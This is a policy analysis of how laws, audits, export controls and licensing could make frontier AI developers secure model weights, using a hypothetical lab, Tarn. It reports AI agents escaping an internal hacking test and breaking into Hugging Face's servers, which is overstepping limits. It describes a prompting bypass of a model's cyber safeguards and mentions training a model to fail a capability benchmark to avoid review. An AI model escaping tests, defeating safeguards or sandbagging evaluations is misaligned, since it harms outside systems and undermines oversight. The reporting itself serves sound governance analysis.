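From 2028, Illinois would require Tarn to be audited. Under the Senate version, the auditor must report whether Tarn has "substantially complied" with the requirements and assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor would find that three hundred people can copy the checkpoints, as Tarn said, and would have no violation to report. An audit is much more useful against a company that lies. If Tarn claimed that only twenty people had access, an auditor could expose the lie by checking the accounts.

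The FRONTIER Act might go further. Within 180 days of enactment, a Commerce Department official would have to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks", including their provisions on weight security. If these requirements made two people approve each copy, Tarn would be admitting to breaking the law when it honestly described its security. But Tarn's lawyers could argue that the phrase allows rules only about what a framework must discuss, not about how secure the company must be. Congress could settle this by explicitly authorizing minimum security standards.

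Because of its size, Tarn would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether its protections were adequate. The bill defines protections as adequate if they are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could easily find that Tarn fails this test and recommend fixes. Tarn would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response.

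It is less clear what would happen if Tarn did nothing. This part of the bill fines developers for refusing access, failing to file responses and misrepresenting facts, but not for inadequate security. The department could perhaps close this gap through its rules, which must address the circumstances "mandating corrective action". An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could restrict Tarn's work until it adopted specified security measures. A developer with, say, $1 billion in revenue over three years would face only the compliance audit, which tests whether it keeps its promises.

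Anthropic's draft would give the government fewer grounds to act against Tarn. The requirements Baker Botts lists include testing, safety plans, public reports, whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside evaluation, but no separate duty to secure weights. A court could halt a model only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Because theft is not one of those causes, the government would have to show that Tarn's unsecured checkpoint was likely to lead to one of them soon, which would be hard to do before anyone had stolen it.

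Tarn would be in serious trouble in the EU, because Article 55 requires adequate protection and being honest about inadequate protection is no defense. The Commission would still have to show that Tarn's security was inadequate, and the meaning of "adequate" is open to argument. Tarn's position would be worse if it had signed the code, because its security goal would then have to cover insiders, and three hundred of them could copy the weights unsupervised.

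Penalties must also be large enough to justify the cost of better security. In the earlier example, better controls cost the developer $200 million a year and saved it $40 million, so it would have to expect at least $160 million a year in penalties before the controls paid for themselves. The EU maximum for Tarn is $180 million, which would barely be enough even if Tarn were certain to pay it every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that continued for 160 days would be enough. Reaching $160 million in California would take 160 separate violations, each fined at the maximum. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, so prosecutors might be able to seek several. Even so, the state fines look small compared with the cost of serious security.

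### California's experience so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and some of its basic terms are still unsettled. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision could determine whether Tarn's three sentences about its research cluster are enough. The Carnegie report also finds that the state needs stronger capacity to evaluate AI and needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report still defends SB 53 as "a critical first step", but says further steps should follow.

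According to the report, the law's approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's text supports this objection. Companies must send the state summaries of some risk assessments and reports of certain incidents, but the law does not require an inspection or an audit. It protects employees who report dangers. A security engineer at Tarn could tell the attorney general about the research cluster, but if Tarn had described the cluster honestly, the attorney general would have little to enforce.

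California has started to build a way to check. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They do not require developers to hire an auditor, although an audit can help a company limit its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that on 18 November he released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and verification throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet law. If the standards covered weight security, Tarn could no longer comply merely by being honest about its weak controls.

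California would then have binding standards, outside checks and a power to stop dangerous work without a license. A license would still add a check before training starts. Suppose Tarn begins an eight-month training run just after its yearly audit, then loosens access controls on the cluster. The next audit could come four months after the run ends, when a thief may already have the finished weights. A yearly license inspection could miss the same change, and more frequent audits would shorten the delay.

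For an established developer that trains one model after another, frequent audits against a binding standard could protect the next model about as well as a license would. But a new company has no earlier audit to rely on. Once the FRONTIER Act was fully in effect, a newcomer would have 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer to publish a framework and hire an auditor. It could spend those 90 days training a frontier model on a cluster that no outsider had inspected.

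## The case for executive national-security powers

Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act tomorrow, the Commerce Department would have another 180 days to write its minimum requirements. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing agencies and laws. Security officials would make voluntary agreements with developers, and the government could fall back on export controls if a developer would not cooperate.

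### Speed and knowledge of the threat

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the White House's senior cybersecurity official, said in August 2026 that a regulatory regime for AI would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He wants a "flexible" arrangement in which companies and the government share information. His point is persuasive for tests of what models can do, since a new model may have abilities that last year's tests didn't cover. It is much less persuasive for weight security, because a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights would be as useful in five years as it is now.

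The government's knowledge of foreign spies is a better reason to give security agencies the lead. Attackers in RAND's top category have expertise years ahead of anything public, so Tarn Labs could not learn their methods from published research. The National Security Agency (NSA) might know those methods and could warn Tarn about a particular attack without publishing a rule that would alert the attacker.

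On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the NSA and other security agencies to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. That work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such help is valuable to a company that wants it, but Tarn could accept the NSA's warning and still let three hundred employees copy its checkpoints.

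### Executive Order 14409

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models.

Suppose Tarn is about to finish a model that is good at hacking. Under the framework, Tarn could ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies would measure its cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would decide whether it passed the threshold. If it did, Tarn could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. Mondaq reports that an earlier plan allowed 90 days.

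Tarn could also skip all of this, because the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

None of these steps requires anyone to inspect Tarn's research cluster. The benchmark measures how well a model can attack other people's computers, so a model could score very high while stored on a badly guarded server. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only when setting terms for the access that developers give the government. According to Mondaq, these terms protect the developer, whose weights or trade secrets might otherwise leak from a federal agency.

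The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The June 2026 export letters

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could act without a developer's consent. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was offered only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one.

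Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required a license to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere, The Straits Times reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the letter also covered foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict.

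On 13 June, a US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The next day, a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

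On 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials, and the government's stated reason became public. Lutnick had written in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern.

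On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence and criteria he had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

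On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

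It is hard to tell how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation handles such assessments for the department. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot reconcile the two accounts without seeing the government's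 evaluation.

### What an export license can control

The letters support the claim that the executive branch can act quickly. Kessler said BIS did not need an interagency review before sending the first one, which took a widely used product offline the same evening. The government also reversed itself in 18 days, which Congress would struggle to do with a statute.

But the government was controlling who could use the models, and the dispute was about a way around a safeguard, not whether someone could steal the weights. Switching off the service left the weights in Anthropic's possession, and a thief would ignore an export license requirement.

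Suppose Tarn received the same letter, and 120 of the 300 employees with access to its research cluster were foreign nationals. Those 120 would lose access that evening. The other 180 could each still copy a checkpoint alone without putting Tarn in breach of the letter. The Commerce Department could improve on this by licensing the foreign employees on condition that two people approve every copy. Tarn would probably accept if it needed those employees. If it could manage without them, it could decline the license and leave the cluster as it was.

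The letter's legality is also in doubt. It relied on two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from a 2018 statute, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get a controlled item.

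Neither power clearly covers using a model over the internet, because customers send questions and receive answers while the model stays on American servers. BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it now. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule, which is tied to particular countries, to require a license for every foreigner.

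An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The withdrawal may mean the court never has to decide whether the letter was lawful, in which case the department could try the same thing again.

Under export law, a letter restricting where Tarn could send its weights would be easier to defend than one restricting who could use its chatbot. Sending a checkpoint to a server in another country would transfer the technology, while a customer typing a question would not.

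### The diffusion rule's conditions for data centers

The Commerce Department had already tried to attach security conditions to export permission. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. A company that wanted to build large data centers abroad could apply for a standing authorization instead of a license for each chip shipment.

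The authorization required an operator to meet the FedRAMP High baseline, the set of security controls that the federal government requires of cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. The operator also had to meet standards for physical security, personnel vetting and independence from suppliers in countries such as China. American and allied companies could qualify for a version covering many countries, but had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

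For a data center abroad, this came close to a security-conditioned license, because the company could import the chips it needed under the authorization only if it met the standard. It did not affect Tarn's American cluster, because chips already in the United States do not need an export license. A developer that trained its models only at home would never have had to apply.

The conditions never took effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. There is therefore no record of whether the conditions would have prevented theft or how many companies could have met them. The episode also shows a weakness of relying on the executive branch, since one administration wrote these conditions and the next abandoned them four months later without a vote in Congress.

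### Is this already licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without admitting it. The think tank says officials now decide what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets early access, and when companies may release them. Congress has not explicitly authorized this, and the public can't read the criteria.

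The best evidence for this case, beyond the Anthropic letters, is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Like critics on the left, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to take part to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose who gets early access,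 which gives developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

The administration answers that participation is voluntary and that the order rules out a mandatory license. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Kessler's testimony makes this answer less convincing. According to S&P Global, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignored the order's process, and that the industry now knew this.

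Tarn could legally release its next model without asking anyone. After June, its lawyers would probably advise against doing so, because an export letter could take the model offline within hours. In practice, then, the critics are right that Tarn needs permission. But under a licensing system, Tarn would normally know what standard it had to meet and could challenge a refusal. Under the export-letter system, it might satisfy every official it spoke to and still receive a letter the following week.

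The administration has some reason for secrecy. If Tarn knew exactly which hacking tasks were in the benchmark, it could train its model to fail them and avoid review. That does not explain why the rest of the framework is secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by early August and still had not published it in mid-October. A White House official said the government need not publish a document merely because it is unclassified, according to an Axios report relayed by the Croatian outlet tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The government will give the criteria only to developers and researchers who need them. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know little about. A newcomer with a frontier model and no contacts in Washington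 could easily be left out.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to rule out. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. The June letter may have been unrelated to that dispute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes letting the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model under a statute that requires disclosure and allows the company to go to court. The night it switched off its models, Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

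Neither proposal would by itself make Tarn guard its weights. The unpublished framework could require this, since the order asks agencies to address cybersecurity and insider risk, but only the companies that officials have briefed would know. Officials have told those companies that the framework's tests will not apply to open-weight models, so a developer could avoid the tests by putting its weights online.

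## The case against mandatory weight secrecy

Opponents of mandatory secrecy think officials were right to leave open-weight models out of the government's tests. The issue became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Around the same time, according to PPC Land, parts of the Trump administration were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models.

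American technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter started with 25 signatories, according to Lichtenberg (2026), and had 77 within three days. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed, although most of their own models are closed, and that Anthropic did not.

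The letter does not object to companies guarding weights they want to keep private, so OpenAI could sign it without changing how it stores its models. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on.

### Should the law exempt open-weight models?

Suppose a license requires SL3 security for any model that gives criminals substantial help with cyberattacks. Tarn Labs sells access to such a model, and Alder, a fictional rival, wants to publish the weights of its own equally capable model.

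If the law makes no exception, it bars Alder from publishing its model. Businesses and universities then lose a model they could have adapted and run on their own computers, without depending on one supplier. Microsoft and the other signatories add that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, needed such a model in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into its servers. The safeguards on advanced closed models treated the company's investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

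The ban would also leave Kimi K3 online. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial channels and foreign providers, where regulators see less. He cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that their employees used prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it does not show that restrictions fail, because a criminal who has to settle for a weaker model can do less damage.

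If the law exempts open-weight models, Alder publishes its model and any criminal can download it, while Tarn spends $200 million a year to stop the same criminals from stealing an equivalent one. Alder's built-in safeguards will not help much, because people can remove them. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop them refusing requests.

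The exemption would also let Tarn avoid a requirement of its license. If a test during training put its model in the SL4 row, Tarn could publish the checkpoint instead of paying for SL4. California's law and the EU code contain something close to this exemption, because their weight security provisions cover only unreleased weights.

Gomes replies that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from closed models too. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can shut that service down, while Alder could not recall its weights.

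A better rule would depend on what a model can do. On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply to the letter in which Dario Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Under such a license, Alder could publish any model that tested below the SL3 row but would have to guard any that tested above it. It would also have to protect its checkpoints until the tests were finished, since it could not know the results beforehand.

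This rule would still ban open release of the most dangerous models. Opponents are right that a government cannot require secrecy for a capability and also let developers publish it. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. If the agency wrongly delays Alder's model, it can allow the release later, but it cannot undo a release it wrongly allowed. That is a good reason for caution with models near the threshold, but not for restricting the many open models well below it.

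### How much time secrecy buys

Keeping a model's weights secret does less good if an open model will soon match it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can bring Chinese developers "within a few months" of the American frontier. Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. CBS News reported Moonshot's claim that its Kimi K3 model still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but consistently outperforms some frontier closed models. Neither Amodei nor Moonshot is a neutral judge of the gap, and the gap in general ability may differ from the gap in a dangerous skill such as designing pathogens.

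Suppose a developer, Tarn, finishes a model at the start of January and an open-weight equivalent appears at the start of July. A thief who takes the weights right away gets a six-month head start, while one who takes them in June gets a month or less. Tarn has spent $100 million on security over those six months, and from July stealing the model would make little difference to public safety.

The value of the six months depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and software companies with early access can fix 150 a month, or 900 by July. If a thief takes the weights at the end of January, 850 flaws are still open to attack. But if Tarn gives no defenders access, all 1,000 flaws remain in July, and secrecy has only postponed the attacks.

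Some developers have used a delay to give defenders time to prepare. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Andy Ogles described a withheld model that roughly 50 large companies had received so that they could fix flaws before adversaries found them, according to Tech Policy Press. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that attackers will soon have frontier models that can find unknown flaws, and urges organizations to make repairs a high priority now.

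A few months' delay would help much less against biological weapons. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenses would take years to prepare. If an equally capable open model will appear in July, guarding Tarn's weights until then does little to prevent a pandemic. This weakens the case for a rule that covers only closed models, but it is also a reason to apply the same threshold to open ones.

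Opponents also tend to count the delay for one model at a time. By July, Tarn will probably have trained a better model, which also needs protection. If Tarn protects each new model, thieves stay about six months behind it indefinitely. This matters most for Amodei's main concern, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States. Stealing Tarn's latest checkpoint could give China equal capability, which he says distillation alone cannot do.

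### Can smaller developers afford it?

The true cost of security is uncertain, but much of it is fixed. If the controls cost $200 million a year, Tarn would spend about 3 percent of its $6 billion revenue on them, while a startup with $400 million in revenue would spend half. Some startups would sell themselves to a larger company, and others would never try to build a frontier model.

The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example, since every customer lost access on the same evening. A business running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept working. Willison thinks the episode made it reasonable to worry that the government might restrict open models too.

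Most startups would not need to pay for SL3, however, because they don't train models dangerous enough to require it. Amodei supports proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. A startup that can raise $1 billion to train a frontier model can probably also raise $200 million to protect it, although its investors will dislike the extra cost.

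The objection is strongest for a company that can train a dangerous model but has little revenue. Exempting it would repeat the gap that revenue thresholds leave in the state laws. It would be better for several developers to rent space in a data center that already meets the standard. Ten tenants sharing $150 million of the cost would pay $15 million each, plus whatever they spent on vetting their own staff. But an attacker who broke into the data center might be able to steal ten companies' weights.

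### Research and whistleblowers

Outside researchers can examine the internal workings of an open-weight model and publish what they find. They would need Tarn's permission to do the same with its model, and Tarn could refuse its critics. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reported a warning from Kevin Frazier, who directs AI innovation and law at the University of Texas School of Law, that only people with enough computing power can do the research "we need to hold these labs accountable". Publishing the weights would solve only part of this problem, since most universities could not afford to run many experiments on the largest models.

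Secrecy rules might also be used against employees. Suppose a security engineer wants to report that three hundred of Tarn's employees can copy its checkpoints. If the license makes every detail of Tarn's security secret, she might break the law by telling a reporter, or even the wrong official. The access logs meant to catch thieves would also show her managers which files she had opened. A government that controls this information could use the same rules to hide its own mistakes. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, its staff member Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee that government secrecy and companies' proprietary technology already keep the public and lawmakers from learning about AI's errors.

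These are good reasons to write secrecy rules narrowly. A license could protect the weights while explicitly allowing employees to take evidence to the regulator or Congress. The engineer can prove her point with a list of accounts, without a copy of the weights. Outsiders can also investigate a closed model. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face incident even though OpenAI had not published the models involved. If a license required developers to give investigators access, outsiders could learn more about Tarn's model than they can now.

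### Is ordinary security practice enough?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants Congress to base any new rules on established cybersecurity practice. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) write that familiar measures such as better monitoring and stronger sandboxing (isolating software during a test) could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face incident. They say new legislation should close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

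Two months later, McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, reported that AI companies' tests had breached many other websites, including that of Australia's healthcare system, and that the developers had not noticed most of the incidents until long afterward. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also blames faulty test environments rather than models outsmarting their developers, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that the Hugging Face incident did not involve open weights; OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though OpenAI kept its weights secret.

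A general duty to take reasonable precautions would also stay useful longer than a list of AI-specific controls. If Congress wrote today's methods of protecting weights into a statute, it might have to amend the statute whenever developers changed how they store or run their models.

But the incidents are also evidence against leaving security to the companies. McKinney and Python describe some of the world's largest technology companies, which knew and could afford the basic precautions but did not take them. A requirement with regular inspections would address this failure. The incidents are weaker evidence about theft, because they involved AI systems escaping tests rather than intruders copying weights.

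The two sides differ little on the lower security levels. Multifactor login and access logs, which RAND puts in SL1, are ordinary practice, and RAND adapted its SL3 controls from a general federal catalog. A license could require developers to follow the current version of such a catalog, so that Congress would not have to update the law. The argument against special requirements is much weaker at SL4, because ordinary corporate security is not designed to stop the state agencies that SL4 is meant to defend against.

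### The First Amendment

If Congress prohibited Alder from publishing its weights, Alder could argue that the law violated its freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Both work for organizations concerned with AI risk and support restricting dangerous models.

Opponents of mandatory secrecy rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author objected that export law required him to get a license before publishing it. A federal district court agreed that the program was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished the program from object code, which gives instructions to a machine and does not communicate ideas to people. Mark and Scher argue that weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses the individual numbers in a model.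 They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss.

Alder would have a decent reply. It might be publishing its weights so that other researchers could study them, and the academic use of Snuffle helped Bernstein's case. Other courts have found that code can be both functional and expressive. But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

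Even if a court decided that weights were speech, Mark and Scher expect that a licensing system would probably survive, because its procedures would give developers enough protection against unfair decisions. They think Congress would first have to pass a law authorizing the system. A rule making AI research classified would be much less likely to survive, because courts presume that such bans on publication are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

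Tarn would have a much weaker constitutional claim than Alder because it does not want to publish its weights. Requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights would not stop Tarn from saying anything. But if the license also prohibited Tarn's researchers from publishing a better training method, they would have a strong case against it.

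## Whether defense and nuclear licensing rules transfer to AI

The United States already checks the security of some private companies before letting them handle classified information or dangerous materials. A defense contractor needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may hold classified information. A plant that processes bomb-grade uranium or plutonium needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Several AI licensing plans borrow from one system or the other. Much of the procedure would suit a company like Tarn Labs, but neither system deals with a privately owned file that has to run on thousands of computers all day.

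### How a company gets a facility clearance

The rules are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Suppose the Navy wants Tarn to build software using classified data.

Tarn cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the manual's section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a federal contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. Tarn must also need the information to meet a legitimate government requirement, exist under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of integrity in its business dealings.

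The government then reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. It wants to know whether a foreigner could use power over Tarn to reach classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Tarn fills in a form about its foreign ties, and the remedy depends on how much power the foreigner has. Suppose another country's investment fund buys shares in Tarn:

- If the stake is too small to put anyone on the board, a board resolution may be enough. It names the fund, describes its shares and certifies that the fund will not get classified information. The board recertifies this every year.
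- If the fund can seat a director but does not control Tarn, the government may accept a security control agreement. At least one cleared American with no previous ties to Tarn or the fund must then join the board.
- If the fund controls Tarn, a special security agreement can let it keep a voice on the board but not a majority. Before Tarn sees Top Secret material, the government usually has to decide that this is consistent with national security.
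- Under a voting trust or proxy agreement, cleared Americans vote the fund's shares independently, and the fund is left with little more than the profits. Tarn then faces no special limits on the secrets it may see.

An AI license could use these remedies almost unchanged. RAND's SL4 already includes vetting of investors, and the manual shows how a company can accept foreign investment without giving the investor access. The form might be harder for an AI company to complete, since it could have customers in a hundred countries. Minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on the program, record an industry complaint that a question on agreements with foreign persons is so broad that it takes months of internal coordination to answer.

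Tarn also has to name three officials. A senior management official is accountable for how the facility runs and cannot delegate that accountability. A facility security officer supervises the protective measures. An insider-threat official runs a program to gather and report signs that an employee may be a danger. One person can hold the last two jobs. All three officials need personal clearances at the same level as the company's clearance. The government can require other powerful executives and major shareholders to get clearances, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information.

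A clearance alone does not allow Tarn to keep secret documents in its offices. The government must separately approve its ability to store them.

After that, government reviewers return periodically, sometimes unannounced, and Tarn must inspect itself at least once a year. Its senior official certifies in writing that Tarn did the inspection and corrected any problems it found.

If Tarn's security weakens, the government can invalidate its clearance. Tarn then cannot win new classified contracts, but it can continue existing ones if the contracting office agrees. If Tarn cannot or will not fix the problem, the government can revoke the clearance, and Tarn must return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The government can also end the clearance if Tarn no longer needs it.

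### How long clearances take

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of this program, oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors. In fiscal 2025, DCSA had 479 staff doing this work and completed 4,634 security reviews. Its baseline schedule is a review every 12 months for sites that hold classified material or operate under a foreign-ownership arrangement, and every 18 months for other sites. It has fallen well short of that schedule. In fiscal 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review, and the agency completed 3,618 reviews.

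Paperwork causes much of the delay. In 2023, DCSA rejected 53 percent of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of the packages that companies submitted for a new or upgraded clearance. On average, a company's package went through the process two and a half times. In March 2026, the agency told NISPPAC it was drafting a handbook to reduce rejections.

The managers' own clearances also take months. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported that in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the fastest 90 percent of industry cases took 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. It also reported that Top Secret takes 243 days under a newer method that averages all cases, with 97 of those days spent on the investigation and 126 on the decision. A company can't get a final clearance until its three officials have theirs, so if they start without clearances, the wait for Top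 Secret is likely to be about eight months, plus any time lost to rejected paperwork.

Building secure rooms can take longer still. An industry representative told NISPPAC that accrediting facilities takes 12 to 18 months.

An AI license that copied this timetable could delay Tarn's training run by as long as the run itself would take, unless one approval covered several models. The manual allows interim clearances while an investigation continues. An AI regulator could likewise grant interim approval to a developer whose security already looked good, but the developer would then start work before the regulator had finished its checks.

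### How the nuclear rules grade material

The NRC's security rules are in Part 73 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its rules for tracking nuclear material are in Part 74. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's regulations, so some details may change.

The rules sort material by how useful it would be for building a bomb. Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The strictest rules apply to uranium enriched to at least 20 percent, to plutonium, and to uranium-233, which is made in reactors.

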